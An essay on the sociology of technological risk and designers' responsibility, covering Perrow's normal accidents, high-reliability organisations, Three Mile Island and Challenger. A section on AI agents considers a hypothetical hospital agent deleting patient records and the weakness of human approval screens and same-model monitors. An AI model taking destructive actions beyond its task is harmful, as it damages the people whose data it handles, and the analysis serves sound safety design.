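# Sociological perspectives on technological risk and the moral responsibility of technology designers

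## Risk, responsibility and design as sociologists use the words

The sociology of technological risk studies how organisations and societies produce the dangers of technology, how they notice or overlook them, and whom they hold to account when something goes wrong. It took shape in the late 1970s and the 1980s, during public disputes over nuclear power and chemical plants, and it overlaps with a branch of moral philosophy that deals with the duties of engineers. Much of this work bears on designers, a word used broadly here for anyone whose decisions shape a technical system before it reaches its users, including the manager who sets the launch date and the person who tests the product.

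### What a risk is

In everyday speech a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Engineers usually want a number. Their standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by some measure of its severity, often the number of deaths. This usage is fairly recent. The Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power plants, introduced it into risk analysis in 1975, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. Two invented chemical plants show how it works:

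- Plant A: a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 people = 0.01 expected deaths a year.
- Plant B: a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people = 0.01 expected deaths a year.

The plants are equally risky by this measure. It is useful because it lets a regulator compare a dam with a railway and spend money where it will save the most lives. But many people would object more strongly to Plant B, which could wipe out a village, and a strict rule of minimising expected deaths doesn't allow for that extra caution or for fairness between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1.0, so the rule requires the first, even though that one person would be very likely to die.

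The calculation also needs a probability, and a reliable one isn't always available. Engineers can count past failures of a valve that factories have used for decades, but they have only expert estimates for a new type of component. Decision theorists use the phrase "decision under risk" only when the probabilities are known, and "uncertainty" when they are missing or incomplete. Most decisions about a new technology fall under uncertainty, even when the safety report gives a probability.

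Sociologists ask about matters that the multiplication omits, such as who makes a risk and who bears it. A river flood and a burst dam may drown the same number of people, but only the dam has an owner. Plant A's ten likely victims might be its own well-paid operators or children at the school next door. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made the question of who bears risk central to his work. Beck (1986) argued that as industrial societies grow richer, conflicts over how to distribute risk join the older conflicts over how to distribute wealth.

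Sociologists also ask who defines the risk. Someone decided to count deaths at the two plants and leave out chronic illness and lost homes. In their introduction to the English edition of Beck's *Risk Society* (1992), Scott Lash and Brian Wynne objected that defining risk as the probability of physical harm puts technical experts in "pole position" and lets them set the terms of debate before anyone else joins. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, asked a related question about when it is ethically acceptable to impose a risk on people who did not choose it.

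The engineer's definition of risk does not include responsibility, as Céline Kermisch observed in *Risk and Responsibility: A Complex and Evolving Relationship*. Responsibility comes in only later, when somebody has to manage the risk that the analysts have calculated.

An engineer could fairly reply that these questions concern what to do about a risk, and that its size is a separate matter. Some social scientists have tried to close the gap by enlarging the formula. The anthropologist Steve Rayner proposed, in a version that van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist (2013), in *Risk and Responsibility*, reproduce:

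R = (P × M) + (T × L × C)

P and M are the probability and magnitude of harm. T is the trustworthiness of the institutions that regulate the technology, L is the acceptability of the principle that apportions liability, and C is the acceptability of the procedure by which those exposed give their consent. The formula does not work if read literally, because the first bracket is measured in deaths and the second has no unit, and a more trustworthy regulator would increase the total. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist concede such technical difficulties. They also doubt that every consideration relevant to accepting a risk belongs in the definition of risk, and the engineer seems to be right on this point.

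An engineer's calculation of risk still depends on values. In *Artificial Intelligence and Risk in Design*, Luusua and Ylipulli (2020) point out that an analyst who calculates how much harm city air does to people with asthma must already have judged that their lives count. They complain that AI researchers had mostly used the word "risk" in its everyday sense without examining it, and they recommend the sociologist Gene Rosa's definition of a risk as a situation or event in which something that humans value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. This definition is looser than probability times harm, but it also applies to a technology for which nobody yet has a credible probability.

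### Five senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" causes at least as much confusion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, examined in *Hart on Responsibility*, to distinguish four senses of the word. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist list nine. Five are enough for most disputes about technology, and the example of an invented bridge will show how they differ.

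A county road bridge collapses under a lorry within the posted weight limit, and a cyclist dies. A weld had cracked, and the county's inspector had found the crack in the spring and reported it in writing the same day. The head of the bridges department read her report, put off the repair for a year to save money, and left the bridge open. The engineer who designed the bridge forty years earlier had followed the building code of the time, which assumed much lighter traffic.

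The lorry driver is responsible for the collapse in the sense of *cause*, just as an earthquake can be responsible for deaths. The designer is also responsible in this sense, though more remotely, because a heavier weld would have held. Neither did anything wrong. The inspector did not cause the collapse, but she is responsible in the sense of *role* because inspecting the bridge was her job, and she did it.

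The head of the department had a job too, but he also had a *duty to prevent* the collapse, which concerns an outcome and covers more than a list of tasks. *Responsibility beyond control* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2023) takes its account of such duties from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. A person with a duty to "see to it" that a bridge stays safe can leave the repairs to others, but he must satisfy himself that some process will keep it safe, check on that process from time to time, and step in when it is failing. If he does all this and the bridge still falls, he has met his responsibility. Someone with no role may also have such a duty. For example, a retired welder who spots the crack from the towpath arguably ought to ring the county.

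The head of the department also deserves *blame*, because he knew of the crack and could have closed the bridge. Suppose he had retired a week before the collapse and his successor had not yet seen the report. The successor would then have had the duty to prevent the accident, but the blame would still belong to the man who retired. *Legal liability* may fall on someone else. In many legal systems, the county would have to compensate the cyclist's family for its employee's negligence, using money from taxpayers who knew nothing of the crack.

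Blame and liability belong to backward-looking responsibility, which means being answerable, or to blame, for something that has already happened. The duty to prevent is forward-looking responsibility, a duty to see to it that something turns out well. The two have different conditions, and many arguments about designers go wrong by confusing them. Blame requires that the person had some control over what happened. Van de Poel and Sand hold that a reasonable suspicion of control is enough to justify demanding an explanation. The coroner may therefore properly call the inspector to account for her part, even though her answer clears her. Liability may require still less. Some legal philosophers hold that having caused a harm can be enough to oblige a person to repair it, even if they are not to blame.

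Responsibility also raises the question of to whom a person is responsible. The legal philosopher Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, treats responsibility as a relation in which a person or an institution, such as a court, holds someone to account for a particular thing as part of a social practice. The designer of the bridge might owe an explanation to her professional association but not to a criminal court. Statements made after accidents often take advantage of the ambiguity of the word. A chief executive who announces that he takes full responsibility has usually accepted a role and promised to prevent a repetition, but has left lawyers to settle blame and compensation.

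### Technology as a sociotechnical system

The bridge fell because of a technical fault, the cracked weld, and an organisational decision to postpone the repair for budget reasons. Social scientists use the term *sociotechnical system* for a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. The idea goes back to researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London, who around 1950 studied British coal mines where new machinery had broken up the small teams the miners relied on. *Society and Technological Risks*, an encyclopedia article, even defines technology itself as the "social and mechanical tools" that people use to accomplish something. Its examples are the design of a nuclear power plant and the vocabulary experts use to discuss evacuating a city after a radiation release from one.

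The idea affects how risk is calculated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. If the valves fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion. But a single fire could destroy all three, or a maintenance crew could make the same mistake on each. The crew's training and schedule are therefore as much a part of the safety system as the valves, and an engineer who has analysed only the valves does not know how safe the factory is.

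An advanced AI model is also a sociotechnical system, and many people make decisions about it. The model is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. In *training*, software first adjusts these numbers until the network predicts text well, then adjusts them further towards answers and actions that human raters, other models or automatic tests score highly. Executives decide how much money and computing power to spend, and researchers choose the data and the scoring standards. *Evaluation* overlaps with training. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside bodies, test what the model can do, how easily people can misuse it, and whether it does things that nobody asked for. Managers then decide whether the results are good enough for *deployment*, to which customers, and with what safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, have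 published policies for this decision, though in most cases the company that wrote the policy also applies it. After release, other firms write their own instructions for the model and connect it to their databases or payment systems. This may turn it into an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by using tools and taking actions on its own. Some developers also publish the model's numbers, after which nobody can recall the model and anyone with enough computing power can retrain it.

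The comparison with the bridge fails in one respect, because an investigator can find the weld on an engineer's drawing, but nobody draws an AI model's behaviour in this way. Staff choose the data, scores and tests, and the behaviour results from the process. If a hospital's booking agent deletes patient records, three people may be responsible as causes: a researcher who chose the training data, the contractor who gave the agent permission to delete, and the manager who skipped a trial period. Whether any of them had a duty to prevent the loss, or deserves blame for it, depends on what each could have known and done.

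### Six works and six views

Sociologists and their neighbours in anthropology and political theory worked out most of the relevant ideas before anyone had built such a model, in less than twenty years:

- 1978: the British sociologist Barry Turner published *Man-Made Disasters*, about the warnings that organisations miss in the years before an accident.
- 1980: the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked, in an essay of that title, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?"
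- 1982: the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky published *Risk and Culture*, on why societies worry about some dangers and ignore others.
- 1984: the American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.
- 1986: Beck published *Risk Society* in German, in the year of the Chernobyl disaster. The concept went on to assume huge importance in sociology, in the judgment of Rasborg (2021), in *Ulrich Beck*.
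- 1996: the American sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision*, on how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986.

These works and some later ones support six views of why technology does harm and who should answer for it. Perrow argued that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident because their parts affect one another so fast and in so many unforeseen ways. Vaughan, who built on Turner, found that an organisation can learn to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable while everyone in it follows the rules. John Downer, a sociologist who studies aircraft and nuclear reactors, argues that some accidents follow from reasonable engineering beliefs that turn out to be false, so designers cannot know enough in advance. Winner, and later the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich, argued that designers build values and assumptions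 about users into what they design. Beck described "organised irresponsibility", in which, as Galantino summarises it, decisions cause harm but it is no longer possible to identify anyone as the cause or the guilty party. Douglas and Wildavsky claimed that a society selects which dangers to fear, and whom to blame for them, in ways that protect its own form of organisation.

Some of these views are compatible. An accident could be both inevitable in Perrow's sense and preceded by the slow acceptance of danger that Vaughan described. But the views differ on whether responsibility lies with individuals, the organisations that employ them, or the society that wants the technology and sets the terms on which companies may build it.

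## The view that complex systems make accidents inevitable

Charles Perrow thought that some technologies would eventually have a serious accident even with careful training and maintenance, and he held the people who chose to build and run them responsible. His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, which he studied for a presidential commission.

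### What happened at Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a sealed loop, under enough pressure to stop it boiling. In the steam generators, this hot water turned a separate supply of water into steam, which drove the turbine. If either flow of water failed, the core could overheat even after the nuclear reaction had stopped. Both failed at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. The order of events below follows Perrow's account in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), which he later summarised in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*.

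1. Water got through a faulty valve into the equipment that purified the steam generators' supply, and the supply stopped.
2. Backup pumps started, but two valves on their pipes were closed. Workers had shut them for a routine test and had not reopened them. Steam generators of this make could boil dry in two or three minutes.
3. The sealed loop could no longer shed its heat, so its pressure rose until a relief valve opened, as it should. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.
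4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. The owner had added the light after an earlier failure of the same valve, but it showed only what signal the valve had received. It did not show the valve's actual position.
5. Emergency pumps began to force water into the loop. The operators saw rising readings in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the loop's pressure, and cut the emergency flow to about half. They feared that the tank would fill completely and damage the plant, and their training had taught them to prevent this.
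6. The water level in the reactor fell until it exposed the core, and more than half of the core melted.

About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. According to the National Academies, the loss of water stopped once the staff closed a second valve, which blocked the path to the stuck one, and the clean-up eventually cost more than a billion dollars. The containment building held, though Perrow thought it was a close call.

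He counted four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any of the four alone, but together the failures produced readings that made no sense. Pressure was low in the core and high in the pressurizer, and no instrument measured the depth of water over the core. So many alarms were sounding that the operators switched some off, and the computer's printed log was at one point an hour and a half behind. Reason's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?* describes cardboard maintenance tags hanging over parts of the control panel.

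The presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators, and so did Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, instead attributed the operators' errors to poor equipment design, confusing displays and inadequate training. Perrow agreed with the consultants, but he also argued that cutting the emergency flow was an error only in hindsight, since some of the manufacturer's own experts had believed before the accident that it was the right thing to do.

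### Complexity and coupling

Perrow called this kind of event a *normal accident*, or system accident. Several failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw, and the structure of the system means that some accident of this kind will eventually happen. Two properties of a system produce normal accidents.

*Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can see at the time. It is high where parts sit close together, where one component serves several purposes, and where operators have to infer the state of the system from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more complex than one with a separate heater for each stage, because a fault can travel along a path outside the order of production. Perrow called systems without such hidden paths *linear*.

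*Tight coupling* is the degree to which one event leads to the next without slack or time to intervene. In a tightly coupled system the steps must follow in a fixed order, delay is impossible, and substitutes work only if the designers provided for them. The two properties vary independently, so they make a table with four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam: if it gives way, everyone understands why, but nobody can stop the flood | A nuclear power plant: operators may not understand the fault, and it spreads within minutes |
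| **Loose coupling** | An assembly line: a fault at one station is visible, and work can wait | A university: departments affect each other in odd ways, but another lecturer can take the class |

Only systems in the top right-hand cell are prone to normal accidents. Perrow also put chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and nuclear weapons there. A dam can kill more people than most of these, but dams usually fail because one component breaks, and he regarded such accidents as preventable.

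When Perrow calls accidents in complex systems inevitable, he means that owners cannot keep lowering the probability of an accident by learning from experience. This is a stronger claim than saying that accidents will happen eventually, which is true of anything with a fixed probability of failure, including dams. If each of 100 plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, for example, the chance of at least one accident is about 63% after ten years and more than 99% after fifty. An engineer who finds a weak component can replace it everywhere, but dangerous combinations of components are harder to find. Three Mile Island had between one and two thousand valves, and even a thousand valves make 499,500 possible pairs and some 166 million possible sets of three. Hardly any of these combinations matter, but nobody can test them all or train operators to recognise the few that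 do. The industry therefore trained its operators for accidents with one main cause, which the designers had anticipated.

### How safeguards can add to the danger

Perrow thought that adding a safeguard, the usual response to an accident, often fails in complex systems because the safeguard is one more part that can break or affect the others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. Its builders had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Three Mile Island, the newly added indicator light gave the operators false reassurance during the accident.

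Safeguards can also share weaknesses, like the three factory valves that a single fire could destroy, and a calculation shows how much this matters. Take two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then the chance of the shared cause plus the chance of two separate failures:

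(0.05 × 1/1,000) + (0.95 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 0.000051, or about 1 in 20,000

The pair is about fifty times less safe than the engineer thought, even though 95% of the failures are still independent. Adding a third safeguard hardly helps if the same cause would disable it too, because the chance that all of them fail stays near 1 in 20,000. In a complex system, the engineer has no good way to find out whether the shared fraction is 5% or 25%, because the shared causes include some that nobody has thought of.

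People may also take more risks when they believe a backup will save them. The booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger had two rubber rings to seal each joint, a primary and a backup. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that the failure of the primary ring made the backup fail too, and that trust in the backup had encouraged managers to launch in cold weather.

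### Whom Perrow held responsible

Perrow based policy recommendations on this theory. In *Normal Accidents* he sorted technologies by how much harm they could do and how hard they would be to replace. He argued that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict others such as genetic engineering and the shipping of dangerous cargoes, and tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and air travel. In a later encyclopedia entry, he added that owners can make a system less dangerous without closing it by building smaller plants, siting them away from cities, and separating parts that don't need to be together. He gave the example of nuclear plants that store spent fuel in pools on top of the plant, which no engineering purpose requires. He also wanted owners to pay the full cost of accidents. In 1981 he suggested that every propane truck in a city should carry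 enough insurance to cover the office blocks it might destroy in an explosion.

Perrow's view of responsibility follows from his idea of a normal accident. In the purest case, he writes, no operator, designer or manager did anything seriously wrong. Blaming someone for the particular failure would then be misplaced, because blame requires some control over what happened. But an owner can foresee that some failures will combine, even without knowing which ones, and somebody controlled the decision to build the system. Perrow attributes that decision to "elites", meaning the owners, officials and experts who promote risky systems and seldom live next to them.

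Perrow still thought people should try to prevent accidents. Most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are ordinary component failures that better management could prevent, and he thought commercial pressure made them more common. Investigations often make things worse. If investigators can blame an operator, the company can conclude that it needs only a better operator. Investigators also tend to blame conditions that were present before the accident without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident.

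### Organisations that rarely fail

In 1984, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work every day and almost never had accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the group included Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown for the US Marines; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. The researchers studied the American air traffic control system, the electricity network of a Californian utility (including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant), and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They did fieldwork, going to sea with the carrier crews and comparing the work they saw with the organisation chart.

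Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported on aircraft carriers, where aircraft land and take off within metres of fuel, munitions and people. Nobody on the ship could know every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely, so the crew divided the work among small groups that stayed in constant contact. The researchers had expected strict adherence to rules, with salutes and formal orders, and were surprised by how flexible the steep naval hierarchy was in daily practice. Even the most junior sailor could call off a landing. Checks also overlapped. At least three people helped set the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and a more senior officer supervised them.

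Perrow argued that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for debate, while complexity requires local control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange fault. He doubted that one organisation could have both. The carrier crews seemed to manage it by letting higher-ranking members decide routine matters and more experienced members direct the flight deck when it became busy.

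The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, turned such observations into a general account. Weick and his co-authors listed five habits of a *high-reliability organisation*, one that runs a hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its hazards suggest. Its staff are preoccupied with small failures and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to day-to-day operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to experience. This account seems much more hopeful for managers than Perrow's, since people can learn all five habits.

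The disagreement was narrower than later summaries imply. Rochlin and colleagues began by granting that the idea of normal accidents seemed "as well grounded in experience as in theory". They were describing exceptions, chosen for their good records. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the researchers studied units that did not necessarily represent the larger organisations they belonged to. Good habits can also lapse quickly. The American submarine Greeneville sank a Japanese fishing boat in 2001 after crew members failed to question their captain. APSF (2003), a patient safety newsletter, describes a culture of reliability that was lost within hours.

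The accident figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals cover all naval aircraft and don't adjust for the number of flights. Over the same decades the navy also introduced angled flight decks and mirror landing systems, so better engineering must account for some of the improvement.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

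The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to decide between the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by applying both to the same evidence. He collected accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, which belong in Perrow's most dangerous category. The forces linked early-warning stations, bombers on airborne alert and command posts so closely that a small technical fault could set off a major false alarm. They also had what the Berkeley researchers considered necessary for safety, including military discipline, generous funding and many layers of backup.

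Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. According to Perrow, who had a stake in that conclusion, Sagan found that training was often ineffective and that units failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, because each was protecting its own interests. Sagan later argued that backup systems may do more harm than good.

But there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence of luck or of effective defences, and counting them won't settle which reading is right. Sagan's evidence about learning is more damaging to the high-reliability school. Its case depends on organisations examining their small failures honestly, and he found units that hid theirs even when nuclear weapons were involved.

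### Is the theory right about Three Mile Island?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents and that its main concepts are too vague to show which ones, so the theory is hard to test. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) then argued that even Three Mile Island, Perrow's model case, was not a normal accident. He attributed it to management failures, especially failures to pass on information.

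Perrow's own article supplies much of the evidence. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, the same type of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had cut the emergency flow there too. The plant was running at about 9% of its power and escaped damage. Kelley, an engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment. His superior supported the proposal. The memo reached the customer services division, where it sat for months while the engineers kept asking for an answer. One of them finally met the manager concerned at the water cooler and was told offhandedly that there was, in effect, no problem, which left him wondering which problem the manager meant. The company sent no warning. An engineer at another utility had separately described almost the same sequence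 of events in a report that the federal regulator had had since November 1977.

Perrow anticipated this objection, arguing that warnings are recognizable as warnings only after an accident. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events each year, and no operator could have kept them all in mind. He also complicates his critics' argument by describing what happened to the new instructions the company sent out after the accident. Some months later they proved dangerous at another plant, and the company changed them back to something close to the old ones.

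Hopkins's account of the accident itself is more convincing than Perrow's. A general flood of reports does not explain why a specific memo, about one valve and one mistaken response, went unanswered while its backers were pressing for a reply. If the company had dealt with the memo, it would quite possibly have prevented this meltdown. The episode of the new instructions does support Perrow's more modest claim that closing one path to an accident in such a plant can open another. Hopkins also notes that a management explanation shifts blame away from the operators just as well as Perrow's does. However, it shifts the blame to managers who ignored a memo and should have run the plant better, rather than to elites who should perhaps not have built it. Diane Vaughan's work on the normalization of deviance examines how an organisation comes to live with such warnings.

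Perrow himself applied the term "system accident" narrowly. His encyclopedia entry says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. A reviewer in MIT Technology Review (2000) had written that the same four disasters bore out his warnings perfectly. Perrow was also struck that there had been only one Bhopal, though hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had run for decades. A leak becomes a catastrophe only if the wind carries it to a nearby population that has had no warning. If the worst industrial disasters of the 1980s were all preventable, then trying harder would have saved far more lives than Perrow's emphasis on structure suggests.

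### The engineers' objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors accept that complexity and coupling make systems dangerous, but they object to how Perrow assigned whole industries to cells in his chart. If the chart were right, industries in the cell for complex and tightly coupled systems should have more accidents than the rest. Commercial aviation is in that cell and is remarkably safe, whereas mining sits low on the chart and has a terrible record. They also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous forms of manufacturing, but this example doesn't count against the chart, since Perrow had put chemical plants among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

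Their stronger criticism rests on a footnote they quote from *Normal Accidents*, in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred how complex or tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the chart cannot explain the accidents. Perrow asked for studies with better measures, and his encyclopedia entry cites one, by Wolf and Berniker, that measured both properties in chemical plants and supported him, though it covers only that industry.

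For designers, the most important point from Leveson and colleagues is that coupling is a choice. Air traffic is loosely coupled because engineers separated it into sectors and kept wide gaps between aircraft, so that a controller's mistake would leave time for correction. Perrow also paid too much attention to backups, which Leveson and colleagues rank among the least effective and most expensive ways of making a system safe. It is better to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, or to make a mistake physically impossible, as with plugs that fit only the right socket. Many such measures also make the system simpler.

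They criticise the Berkeley school just as strongly. By an engineer's definition, air traffic control and peacetime carriers are loosely coupled, so their safety is consistent with Perrow's theory. Safety was also most of these organisations' job. In peacetime a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little loss, which a company with customers and competitors cannot easily do. A junior sailor can stop a landing because an aborted landing is nearly always safe at sea, but at a crowded airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini also described high-reliability organisations as having "nearly full knowledge" of their technology, which few organisations working with a new technology could claim.

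Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools also assume accidents begin when something breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost although every part did what its specification required. The legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, and the software read this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. More reliable legs would not have prevented the loss. This case extends Perrow's point about unforeseen interactions and also gives designers a way to address them, because somebody could have checked how the legs and the software would affect each other.

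### Where AI belongs on the chart

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. Nobody can fully predict what a large neural network will do, and after an error it may be unclear whether the fault lay in the data, a sensor or an attack. Many systems also act faster than a supervisor can respond, and their owners often compete with one another. Aircraft carrier crews learned from near misses, but Maas adds that with an opaque system people may not know what a near miss looks like, which would make the crews' approach hard to copy.

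He makes an exception for complex systems that are loosely coupled because their output has to pass through slow human institutions. A program that advises a court on sentencing may be badly biased, but the court acts slowly enough that somebody has time to spot a pattern of errors.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, likewise described AI in general at the time as highly complex but loosely coupled. Older translation programs, for example, worked in separate stages, and engineers could check the output of each, whereas a neural network goes from one language to the other with no checkpoint in between. They considered the coupling loose because few developers were connecting models to each other, but they predicted that future models would be tightly coupled. They also proposed two additions to Perrow's scheme. AI is widely available, unlike a reactor, so the possible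 points of failure are spread across the world. It is also incomplete, in the sense that people use it knowing that it works only some of the time.

The prediction about coupling has largely come true for AI agents, which are built to connect to other software. But agents fall into different cells of Perrow's grid. An agent that drafts letters for a clerk to read and post is loosely coupled, even if its model is opaque. The hospital booking agent described earlier, which had permission to delete patient records, is tightly coupled because a deletion takes effect before anyone can object. Agents that work in large numbers and pass messages to one another are the clearest candidates for Perrow's most dangerous cell. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a case to examine.

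An AI agent's coupling depends on its permissions and connections, so it is more a matter of choice than a reactor's. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening it with a screen that asks the user to confirm each important action. Maas gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft although human operators were nominally in charge, because the operators had got used to approving what the system proposed. A tired administrator who has already confirmed two hundred actions that day is likely to do the same.

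Developers can also have one model check another's work, but two copies of the same model have the same training and are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If each misses a dangerous action once in 1,000 times and half of those misses are shared, both will miss it about once in 2,000 times, so adding the second copy only halves the risk. Maas recommends using different kinds of model for this reason, and also recommends limiting an agent's speed and independence outside the setting it was designed for.

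Slack of this kind reduces efficiency. If the hospital holds every deletion for a day before it becomes final, it loses some of the speed it bought the agent for. Perrow described the same tradeoff in nuclear power, where Canada's reactors were reportedly more tolerant of errors than the American ones but far less efficient, and American utilities chose efficiency.

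## The view that organisations come to accept danger

Barry Turner was interested in warnings like the memo that Babcock and Wilcox left unanswered before Three Mile Island. In *Man-Made Disasters*, published the year before that accident, he argued that large disasters take years to develop. He called these years the *incubation period*, when signs of trouble pile up but nobody notices them or puts them together.

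He worked from the reports of public inquiries into British accidents. His first article on the subject, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), compared three of them. One was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The local council had complained to the coal board about the heaps years earlier. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists the stages he found:

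1. People share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions that fit those beliefs.
2. Events that contradict the beliefs accumulate unnoticed. This is the incubation period.
3. An incident exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure.
4. The disaster follows at once.
5. Rescuers and managers make quick, improvised changes.
6. An inquiry reports, and people revise their beliefs and precautions.

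Turner gave several reasons why the second stage can last long. People may concentrate on a small problem that hides a larger one, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. The relevant facts may be scattered among departments. Safety rules may be so out of date that nobody minds when workers break them. Most people are also slow to fear the worst. Turner also said that organisations coordinate their members partly by getting them to neglect the same things.

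Perrow said that he and Turner had little in common, because Turner studied culture and he studied structure. But Perrow counted few disasters as system accidents and attributed the vast majority to organisational and cultural causes, so even on his account Turner's kind of explanation fits most disasters. Perrow's complaint about accident investigations also applies to Turner's theory, because organisations that never have a disaster probably have neglected warnings in their files too. To be convincing, the theory needed to explain how people who did see a warning came to think it harmless, as Diane Vaughan did for the space shuttle Challenger.

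### The damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past both rubber O-rings in one of the booster joints. A presidential commission found that NASA had flown for years with damaged O-rings while under pressure to keep to its schedule. It also found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch the night before. Most people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

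In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary of her research for forest firefighters, Vaughan (1997) recalls that many of her first assumptions about the case were wrong. She used the commission's five-volume report, a congressional report and her interviews, but her most important source was the mass of original engineering documents and interview transcripts in the National Archives. She put the decisions in chronological order and asked what the engineers knew at each date, because anyone who starts from the explosion will read every earlier document as a warning.

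Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that engineers had found erosion on the primary O-rings after 14 of the 24 earlier flights, including nine of the last ten. On some flights the backup ring had eroded too. NASA had put the seals in its most serious category, for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill someone. That category was supposed to hold up launches, but officials waived the restriction each time.

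The designers had expected no damage, so the first erosion was a sign that the joint did not work as they had predicted. The team responsible for the boosters analysed it and decided it was acceptable, because the second ring would hold if the first failed. Vaughan considers this the critical decision. After it, the team treated later damage as significant only if it was worse than what they had already accepted.

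| What the engineers found | How they interpreted it | Vaughan's term |
|---|---|---|
| Damage on some flights, then several flights without any | They had found a cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and fixed it | Mixed signal |
| The worst damage so far, in January 1985, after three nights at about −7 °C | Cold might be to blame, but so might other things, and Florida was unlikely to have such a cold spell again | Weak signal |
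| Erosion on every flight from mid-1985 | A new procedure for positioning the rings made erosion more likely, so this was what they had predicted | Routine signal |

Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. The team first saw a piece of evidence as a sign of danger, analysed it, and then reclassified it as normal. Each decision seemed minor and correct at the time and became the baseline for the next. One manager told her that "you can't go back" after accepting the first anomaly.

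Their reasoning was less strange than it looks now, because the shuttle was a new kind of vehicle and needed repairs after every flight. In a 1981 document called "The Acceptable Risk Process", NASA recognised that some risk would always remain and required staff to analyse it before each flight. Staff routinely used phrases like "acceptable erosion".

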